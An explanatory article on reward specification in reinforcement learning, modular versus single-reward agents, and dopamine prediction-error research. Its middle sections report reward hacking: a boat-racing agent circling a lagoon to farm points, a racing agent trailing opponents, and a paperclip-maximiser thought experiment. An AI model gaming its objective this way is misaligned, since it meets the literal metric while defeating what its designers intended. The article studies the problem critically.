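# Reward specification for agents without a clear reward, and modular reinforcement learning

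## What a reward function is and why it is hard to specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent may be a robot or a program that plays a video game, and neuroscientists and philosophers also use the theory to describe rats and people. Most research in the field takes the reward as given and asks how an agent can get more of it. A game has a score that can serve as the reward, but somebody has to invent one for a household robot, and nothing outside an animal scores its behavior. One response is to divide the agent into parts called modules and train each on its own reward, instead of looking for one reward for the whole agent. It is unsettled whether this makes the rewards easier to get right or only moves the difficulty to reconciling the modules' choices of action.

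### A corridor with five cells

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) introduces the vocabulary with a small example. Five cells form a column. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells, numbered here 1 to 3 from the top, and the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, which here is its cell. The *actions* are up and down. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each state or action. Here it gives 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for everything else, which makes "always go down" the best policy. The *reward signal* is the numbers the agent receives. An agent that walks straight down from cell 1 gets 0, then 0, then 1.

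The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, called the return. With γ = 0.9, the walk down from cell 1 has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state, and it depends on what the agent does afterwards. The Q-values below are for an agent that takes the best available action at every later step.

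| Cell | Action | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | up | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0 only the next step's reward counts, so an agent in cell 1 or 2 has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, so from cell 2 a detour upwards is as good as the direct route. At γ = 0.9 the shortest route is best from every cell. Murphy notes that the designer chooses the discount factor, just like the reward function, and has to make it reflect the behaviour they want.

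### Q-learning and Sarsa

An agent that had this table would only need to pick the larger number in each cell. It starts without the table and without a map of the corridor, so it has to estimate the Q-values from the steps it takes. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The Q-learning rule for revising the estimate is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

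and the Sarsa rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the estimate. The bracket holds an error, the gap between what the step has just revealed and what the old estimate predicted. In the Q-learning rule, the term after γ is the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent really takes next. (The name spells out the ingredients: s, a, r, s′, a′.)

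Q-learning here starts with every estimate at 0 and uses η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only the estimate for going down from cell 3 changes, from 0 to 1. The value of the goal then spreads backwards one cell at a time. The next time the agent steps from cell 2 to cell 3, the estimate for that step rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After that, the estimate for the step from cell 1 to cell 2 can rise to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

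The two rules differ when the agent takes an action other than its best one, which it must sometimes do to explore. Suppose the estimates for γ = 0.9 are already right, and the agent steps from cell 1 down to cell 2 and then, at random, back up. Q-learning values the first step at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as if the agent had continued down. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66, because the agent turned back. Q-learning therefore estimates what the best policy would earn, even from records of another agent's behaviour, while Sarsa estimates what the agent's current policy earns, including its random moves. With a table like this one, both converge on the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably, though for Sarsa the probability of random moves must also fall to zero. The difference matters more for a module inside a larger agent,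 because another module may choose the next action.

### The two jobs of a reward function

The reward of 1 at the bottom of the corridor defines which behaviour is optimal and provides the feedback the agent learns from. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these roles evaluation and guidance, and points out that conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both. A designer can instead use one function to judge the agent and build a different one into the agent to guide its learning.

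Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tried this with a simulated bird that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer's reward is 1 point per worm eaten. In one version, the bird cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square, and its observations do not include where it has already looked. With the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than 0.00001 worms per step, far worse than a bird that moved at random (0.006). The researchers then searched for a better internal reward by varying the weights on eating and on taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. With the best weights they found, 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. A bird that kept track of where it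 had looked ate 0.115.

A reward function can specify the goal exactly and still be close to useless for learning. These are toy worlds, though, and in a companion experiment the advantage of a separate internal reward disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the most the grid ever required. Bratman and colleagues show more generally that a separate guiding reward helps only agents that are limited in some way, as all agents are in practice.

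Engineers run into the same trouble when a reward arrives very rarely. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) recounts how OpenAI's team for the video game Dota tried rewarding its agent only for winning and penalising it for losing. Training was about ten times slower than with the team's usual reward, a weighted sum of many signals from the game, and progress levelled off partway. Adding rewards along the way, known as *reward shaping*, makes the two jobs conflict, because a bonus meant as guidance also counts towards what is optimal.

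### The boat that did not finish the race

The *reward specification problem* is the difficulty of writing or learning a reward function that, when maximised, produces what the designer wants. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

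*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, also commonly called "reward hacking". It attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which had worked in the boat's case. It also treats the boat as a case of bad reward shaping, in which points for targets changed the optimal policy. OpenAI's account fits that reading only loosely, since the points were already part of the game and the researchers' mistake was to treat the game's score as the goal.

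The corridor fails in the same way if the designer keeps the reward of 1 at the bottom but adds a bonus of 0.2 for each entry into cell 2, to encourage the agent to get that far. An agent in cell 3 can finish and collect 1, or it can move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and collect 0.2 every second step. With γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), about 1.05, so the optimal policy is never to finish. With a bonus of 0.1 the loop is worth only 0.53, and the agent finishes. But if γ is 0.99, the same bonus of 0.1 makes the loop worth about 5, and looping is optimal again. The designer cannot tell whether a bonus is safe from the bonus alone, because that also depends on the layout of the corridor and the discount factor γ.

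This fault has a known fix. Murphy cites a proof that shaping does not change the optimal policy if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a fixed number to each state. Let Φ be 0.2 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Entering cell 2 now adds 0.18, and leaving it subtracts 0.2, which is also 0.18 when discounted by one step, so the bonuses around the loop sum to zero. But if the original reward is a poor stand-in for the goal, as the CoastRunners score was, the shaped reward has the same flaw, because the optimal policy is unchanged.

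Better algorithms do not help either, and may make the problem worse. A weaker learner, for example, might never have found the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification that a poorer one would miss.

In practice, designers mostly watch the agent and patch the reward. Mathewson describes how Sony AI's researchers first rewarded their Gran Turismo racing agent for progress around the track. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, which kept earning it reward without risking a collision, so the researchers had to add rewards for overtaking. This approach is workable in a simulator, where a bad race does no harm. It also relies on people recognising bad behaviour when it appears, and reward hacking is less clearly defined than the examples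 suggest. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opened with the boat example and remarked that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it, before offering a formal definition.

### Agents without a clear reward

OpenAI's researchers could say what they had wanted and see that the score did not match it. For some agents, nobody can make that comparison. Nobody wrote a reward function for a rat, and it receives no score from outside. Its reward has to arise inside the animal, and more than one thing may serve as reward. *Value Internalization* (2024) lists human motives that need no external reinforcement, including play, exploration, the warm glow of altruism and pride in work that no one is watching. It suggests that natural selection has probably shaped both these motives and the responses to external rewards.

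In people, the candidates for reward differ in which of the two jobs they can do. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us, and finds two opposing demands. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be something a person actually tries to achieve. Innate signals from food, sex and bodily harm are simple enough. But if they are also the goal, then science and love are only means to more of them, and the best life consists of pressing a button that produces them. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are better candidates for what people aim at, but people have to learn them, and that learning already needs something to aim at. De Font-Reaulx separates the two jobs, as Sorg and colleagues did deliberately in their simulated bird.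 He argues, without an experiment, that innate signals serve as evidence about a separate quantity, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise.

A robot in someone's home has designers with intentions, like the boat, but no score in its surroundings, like the rat. Mathewson observes that in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of, the reward came from human judgement, usually as code that somebody wrote into a world that was also code, whereas "we do not program the world" that a home robot works in.

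### One reward or several

One approach to such an agent is to find or construct a single reward for the whole agent. An agent that learns this way is called a *single-reward agent* (or "monolithic"). If it has to eat, drink and avoid predators, its designer writes one function that scores meals, drinks and escapes on a common scale, and the agent learns one set of Q-values from the result. The reward hypothesis, which supports this approach, is the claim that maximising one cumulative number can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes.

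In *modular reinforcement learning*, each concern gets its own learner. A food module is rewarded only for eating, a water module only for drinking, and a safety module only for staying out of reach of predators. Each learns its own Q-values, often from only part of the state, and an *arbitrator* uses their preferences to choose the agent's action. Humphrys argues in *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning* that because larger problems have more states and more complex reward functions, it is worth looking for subproblems with smaller state spaces and simpler rewards. If an agent distinguishes ten distances to food, ten to water and ten to the nearest predator, a single table of Q-values has to cover 1,000 states, while three modules need ten each, although the food module then has no information about predators.

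Reinforcement learning researchers have long divided tasks into sub-tasks, but Humphrys points out that much of the earlier work dealt with sub-tasks that run to completion one after another. He is interested in sub-tasks that act in parallel, interrupt each other, and can typically be satisfied only in part. Hunger and thirst are an example, because when food and water are in different places, each step towards one may be a step away from the other.

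## What a single reward can and cannot express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* supports the case for single-reward agents. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes the hypothesis, according to which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If this is right, no goal requires dividing an agent into modules, though doing so may make the agent easier to train.

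*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the more ambitious claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, whereas this claim is about the abilities an agent would pick up while pursuing almost any of them. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. The exact reward may not matter much. An agent that received +1 for each round pebble it collected might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help it and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation.

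Even if that is true, it doesn't help a designer who wants a particular outcome. In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent agent that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. A careless choice of reward matters more as the agent gains more abilities from it.

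### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because the world is uncertain, the preferences must also cover *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, it always produces a lottery over histories at least as good as the other's.

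The first four conditions come from the expected utility theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed for economics. *Completeness* means that for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. An agent may be indifferent between them but can't leave them unranked. *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which rules out cycles.

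*Independence* requires that mixing the same alternative into two options doesn't change which one is preferred. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever the probability of heads, as long as it is the same for both. *Continuity* requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as getting a banana for sure.

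Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history so that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. When step t follows history h, the agent can receive the reward u(h followed by t) − u(h), which is the amount by which the step raised the utility. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require a complete record of that history. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, as the reward in the five-cell corridor did.

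A fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*, closes the gap. Take any two futures A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The strength of the preference for A over B must then shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. "Strength of preference" sounds as if it already assumes numbers, but lotteries can express it. The agent must be indifferent between these two:

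- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B;
- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A.

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and the step t has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5. Then t followed by A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and t followed by B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so putting t first halves the difference between them from 6 to 3. The first lottery, with a ⅔ chance of t followed by A and a ⅓ chance of B, is worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 4, or about 5.33. The second, with a ⅔ chance of t followed by B and a ⅓ chance of A, is worth ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 10, which is the same.

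Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ represent them, with u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The discount can vary from step to step, so the theorem covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Within a step, the same discount applies to every concern, unlike in a modular agent where each module has its own discount factor.

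The fifth condition excludes preferences in which the past reverses the order of two futures. A hungry animal may still value a meal more than a sated one does, provided that its hunger is part of what it observes. But if two pasts lead to the same observations from then on, the agent must rank its options the same way after either past, unless a discount of zero has made it indifferent.

### One window open

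In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start instead from the desired behaviour. In their setup, a designer, Alice, can communicate a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through a Markov reward. The task can take one of three forms. Alice may have a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. She may rank policies, perhaps as great, good and bad, and leave some unranked. Or she may rank *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This lets her ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point in under twenty. For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

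When only one policy is acceptable, a reward can usually express it. Alice can give Bob a reward of 1 whenever he takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Silver and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they wrote that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. Difficulty arises when several policies are acceptable but a mixture of them is not.

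The main counterexample has two states and two actions. In a concrete version, a robot alternates between a left room and a right room. In each room it either opens the window or shuts it, and it observes only which room it is in. The owner wants exactly one window open and does not care which, so two of the four policies are acceptable: open left and shut right, or shut left and open right.

Suppose a reward makes two policies optimal, one that opens the left window and shuts the right, and one that does the reverse. Opening and shutting must then both be optimal in each room. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so opening both windows and shutting both are optimal too.

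In this example, no reward can meet even the weaker requirement that each acceptable policy score higher than each unacceptable one. A policy's value depends on its reward in the left room plus its discounted reward in the right room. The two acceptable policies together include each action in each room exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the owner wanted *at least* one window open, a reward of 1 for each opening would meet the weaker requirement. It would put the three acceptable policies above the fourth, although it would not make them equally good.

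Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, but any direction will do. They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures also occur outside contrived cases. It is harder to say how often a designer would meet one, because people do not choose their tasks at random.

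### Adding memory

A reward that depends on history can express what the owner of the two windows wants. The robot receives 1 whenever its action differs from the one it took in the previous room. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 at every step after the first, and the other two earn nothing.

The window task also breaks the fifth condition here. Whether the robot should open or shut the right window depends on what it did in the left room, which its observations do not record. If the state includes the previous action, "right room, left window open" and "right room, left window shut" become different states, and the reward is Markov again. In the shorter *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using their method for finding rewards to test the state description. If the method finds no reward, the description may be missing something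 the task needs.

Memory also lets an agent achieve some goals about risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses another 0 or 1. If it wants a high total but strongly dislikes variation, it should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. It can only do this if it remembers the first number.

Adding memory makes the learning problem larger. A reward that depends on the last 20 choices between two actions distinguishes more than a million histories, and a learner with a separate estimate for each would see most of them rarely or never. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. The window task avoids this problem because it requires remembering only one action.

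### Goods that cannot be compared

Memory does not help an agent that has no preference to begin with. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. A walk on the beach and eating breakfast may also be incomparable, since it is unclear what common scale would measure both. Completeness means that every such pair can be ranked, ties included, and anyone who writes down a Markov reward has assumed this, knowingly or not.

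Being unable to rank two options is different from considering them equal. If a judge considers a just sentence and a merciful one exactly equal, the judge should prefer a slightly more just version of the first to the merciful one. If the judge still cannot rank the improved sentence against the merciful one, no assignment of numbers fits, because the improved sentence needs a higher number than the original, yet both would need the same number as the merciful one.

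Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, extend the objection to biology. They argue that evolution produces organisms for different niches, and that there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. That may be true, but it concerns comparisons between organisms. A single grasshopper could still have a complete ranking of the things that might happen to it.

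The objection has limited practical force for an agent that has to act. The judge will pass some sentence, and a robot with two incomparable errands will start with one of them. But incomparability casts doubt on the assumption that such choices reveal a consistent ranking. An agent with separate modules would still have to choose, although its arbitrator could pick one option without ranking it above the other. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask researchers to know what they give up when they write a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not reject the reward hypothesis.

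### A compromise that no weighting selects

Vamplew and colleagues object more specifically to Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. The claim is true, but maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a balanced outcome. Suppose an animal can end the day with one of three combinations of food and water: (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). An animal that needs both should choose (4, 4), but for any positive weights, at least one of the other combinations has a higher weighted sum.

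If food has a weight w between 0 and 1 and water has a weight of 1 − w, the three outcomes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For any w, at least one of the first two outcomes scores 5 or more, so no weighting makes the compromise the highest-scoring outcome.

| Food, water | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 0, 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
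| 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The compromise is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other available outcome is better in one respect without being worse in another. If the Pareto-optimal outcomes are plotted on a graph, (4, 4) lies in a dent between the other two. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no linear weighting gives the highest score to a point in such a dent.

However, a reward can depend on the final totals in any way the designer likes. If it equals the smaller of the two at the end of the day, the compromise scores highest, as the last column of the table shows. The same construction that turned utilities into rewards lets the agent receive any increase in the smaller total as it happens, instead of waiting until evening. With 3 units of food and 1 of water, the next unit of water gives a reward of 1 and the next unit of food gives 0. The agent has to keep track of both totals, but once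 they are part of its state, this is an ordinary Markov reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions recent work that adds running totals in a similar way, for goals such as keeping a quantity within a range.

So the example shows a problem with adding up objectives with fixed weights, but not with single rewards in general. It also depends on each day mattering separately. An animal that tossed a coin every morning to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. It should toss the coin if it can store the surplus, but not if a day without water is fatal. A designer who combines two objectives has to decide whether to apply the formula to each outcome and then average the results, or to average the outcomes first and then apply the formula, because the two procedures can lead to opposite policies.

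### Strict priorities and risk budgets

A single reward cannot express some other goals even when the agent remembers everything. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a strict priority, or *lexicographic* ordering, which they say no single number can represent. Suppose a taxi must put safety first and use speed only to break ties. No gain in speed can then compensate for any increase in the probability of a crash, so there is no break-even point and continuity fails. With a finite list of outcomes and no chance involved, a large enough weight on safety would produce the same ranking, but no weight is large enough once the probabilities can be arbitrarily small. However, a taxi that followed this rule would never leave the depot, because every trip carries some risk. People who say "safety first" usually mean that accidents should carry a very large penalty, which a single reward can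 express.

Risk budgets are harder to dismiss. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of the form "maximise one quantity, on average, while keeping the average of another above a limit" can violate independence. This can happen, for example, when an animal has three places to spend the day.

| Place | Food | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed patch | 6 | −1 |
| Sheltered patch | 2 | 0 |
| Burrow | 0 | 1 |

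The animal wants as much food as possible with an average safety margin of at least 0. It must prefer the sheltered patch to the exposed one, because the exposed one breaks this limit. If it instead spends a random half of its days in the burrow and the rest in the sheltered patch, it averages 1 unit of food and a margin of 0.5. With the exposed patch in place of the sheltered one, it averages 3 units and a margin of exactly 0, which meets the limit. The exposed patch is now the better choice, even though the only change was to mix the same alternative into both options.

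The best policy is to choose at random between the exposed patch and the burrow. No single reward can make this mixture better than both of its parts, because its expected reward lies between theirs. The designer could replace the budget with an added reward of 3 for each unit of safety margin. The exposed patch and the burrow would then both score 3, so the mixture would be optimal, but so would going to the exposed patch every day, which violates the budget.

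Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals do not always fit their notion of a goal. Hamidi and Deacon draw the opposite lesson. They concede that a single reward can represent many drives, because a fixed formula can combine the drives and the state can include any context they depend on. But they argue that a drive is more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise, because temperature and hydration have lethal limits, and they model this with the risk budget. This model fits the biology badly. A lethal limit applies every day, not to an average over many days, so safe days cannot make up for a fatal one. A single utility function can account for this by treating death as a very bad outcome. Limits on averages are more natural as engineering requirements, such as a cap on a fleet's rate of breakdowns.

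Several separate rewards can express more goals than a single reward can. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof of this by Miura, and add that each of the extra goals violates at least one of the conditions. Whether this is a problem with single rewards or with the extra goals depends on how binding one considers the conditions. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals pursue many objectives at once, but whether the brain still carries a single reward signal is a question for neuroscience.

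### From existence to specification

A single reward exists for most of the goals in these examples, but a designer still has to find it. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In one test, a small grid with a goal and a fire, an agent using the resulting reward quickly learned one of the two very cautious policies the researchers had chosen. An agent with the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm requires a full description of the environment and the set of acceptable policies, and a designer who could supply both would already know how the agent should behave. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies to sort into acceptable and unacceptable.

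A second obstacle is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, as Abel and colleagues prove. Someone building a robot for homes they have never seen may therefore be unable to choose a single reward for it in advance, even if they know exactly what it should do in each home.

Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for constructing a reward, which starts from preferences that already satisfy all five conditions. Few people could supply such preferences, since they would have to include exact break-even points between any outcomes the robot might bring about. Abel and colleagues repeat an example from Littman and others, who noted how hard it is to assign a meaningful numerical penalty to a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor. Abel and Ho observe that researchers studying goals have so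 far given little attention to how long a description of someone's preferences would be, or how much computation it would take to use.

Vamplew and colleagues similarly object that saying the squirrel maximises a reward called "survival" gives an engineer no idea how to build a signal that would produce squirrel-like behaviour. They expect that specifying several rewards will typically be easier than designing one that captures every factor of interest, though they argue for this rather than test it experimentally. Even when a single reward could express the goal, designers may not use it. Winning the CoastRunners race is easy to express as a single number, but the researchers trained the boat on the score.

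## Whether the brain carries one reward signal

Vamplew and colleagues may be right that animals pursue many objectives at once, but a brain could still combine those objectives into a single reward. Neuroscientists who say that the brain has one reward signal can mean any of three things.

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | The brain scores meals, drinks and escapes on the same scale | Parts of the brain that score outcomes by different rules |
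| One teaching signal | Every part of the brain that learns receives the same error | Parts that learn from different errors |
| One scale for choice | The brain compares all options by a single quantity | Choices that it makes without such a quantity |

Evidence for one claim need not support the others. A modular agent could learn about food and water from separate rewards, then add up its modules' Q-values to choose an action. It would have one scale for choice but meet none of the other claims. Another agent could have one reward function and one teaching signal but learn only which action to take, not what the options are worth.

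### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Most of the evidence about teaching signals comes from dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release in the striatum, which helps to select actions, and in other parts of the forebrain. The leading theory is that dopamine carries a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before:

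δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the return the animal expects from state s onwards. The formula is the bracketed term in the Sarsa rule, with states in place of state-action pairs.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague connected this formula to recordings from monkeys in 1997. As The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes the experiment, the monkeys learned that a flash of light came before a bit of juice or apple. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the formula gives these errors:

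| Event | r | V before | V after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No juice after the light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The neurons behaved much the same way. At first they fired more when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. Other teams later found the same pattern in rodents. But Luke Coddington, a neuroscientist quoted by The Transmitter, says well-trained animals usually still show a sizeable response to the reward itself.

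Newer recordings extend the pattern to other species. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Encoding of Reward Prediction Error Signals*, recorded from the midbrain of three pigeons and found more activity at the outcome early in training and more at the cue later. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured dopamine in the lining of the nose in healthy people. The dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue both in a conditioning task with liquid rewards and in an economic game played for money.

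These results are better evidence for the formula than for a single teaching signal. In an experiment with one cue and one reward, neurons have little opportunity to respond differently from one another. The pigeon study pooled the activity of neurons near each electrode, so it could not have detected differences between them. Dopamine in the nose may also behave differently from dopamine in the striatum. Anatomy provides some independent evidence for a single signal, because each dopamine neuron branches through a large area of the striatum, which suits broadcasting one signal better than sending separate signals to different parts.

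### Neurons with different errors

Experiments with more complex tasks challenged the idea that dopamine neurons broadcast a uniform signal. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and their colleagues reported imaging 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice as they ran down a virtual corridor where towers appeared on both sides. The mice earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. The neurons responded alike when the water came, but during the run some responded to towers, some to the mouse's position and some to its direction of view. Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected a "very simple story" to explain the data, but it did not.

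Daw, Witten and their colleagues then revised the theory. In their model, each neuron sees only part of the brain's description of the situation and computes an error for that part. With N neurons, neuron i has the error

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s),

where the partial predictions Vᵢ add up to V. The errors therefore add up to the original δ. Take two neurons and set γ to 1. A tower on the left might raise the first neuron's prediction by 0.3, while a change of position lowers the second's by 0.1. Their errors are 0.3 and −0.1, and the total is 0.2. When water worth 1 arrives, each neuron receives the same 0.5, minus whatever it had predicted.

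The model explains why the neurons differ during the run and agree at the reward. It also predicts that a neuron's response to a tower depends on more than what the mouse sees. A tower that adds to the side already ahead makes a correct turn more likely, so it should produce a larger response than a tower on the other side, and in the recordings it did. Joshua Dudman, who favours a different theory, objects that the model matches the data only qualitatively.

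If the errors mix again when they reach the striatum, the model still has one teaching signal. If they stay separate, different areas learn from different errors about the same reward. In both cases r is a single number, so variation between dopamine neurons is not in itself evidence for modules with their own rewards. The variation may also have other causes. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that reach one part of the striatum. These responses fit the revised model, but could instead come from a visual area of the midbrain.

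An earlier review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019), defends the original theory by separating the brief, stereotyped prediction error response from slower, more varied changes in activity that accompany behaviour. The review concedes that it is unclear how the varied activity could emerge from a prediction error.

### Errors about actions, cues and flavours

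*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal in mice that seems unrelated to reward. Thirsty mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one side if most were low and to the other if most were high. A fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine in the ventral striatum (near the front) in seven mice and in the tail of the striatum (at the back) in ten. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and dipped without it. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the sensor and barely responded to the outcome.

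The movement signal shrank as the mice learned. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew again, although the movement was not new. They interpret the signal as an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal had predicted it. If a mouse goes left half the time after low tones, each move to the left has an error of 0.5. Once it goes left nine times out of ten, the error is 0.1. Learning from this error strengthens whichever action the mouse took, whether or not it was correct.

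To test whether the signal drives learning, the team triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the stimulated side for that sound. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not have this effect. Mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received stimulation in the tail, so it does not seem to have felt good or bad.

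A learner with only this signal does not learn the task, because it starts by choosing at random and learns to keep doing so. In simulations, a learner with only reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one with both kinds of error mastered it faster. Consistent with this, nine mice without the dopamine neurons that reach the tail learned more slowly than five controls and reached a lower level of performance. Switching off neurons in the tail consistently affected choices only once mice were getting more than about 65 per cent of trials right. The tail seems to take over actions that a reward-based learner has already found.

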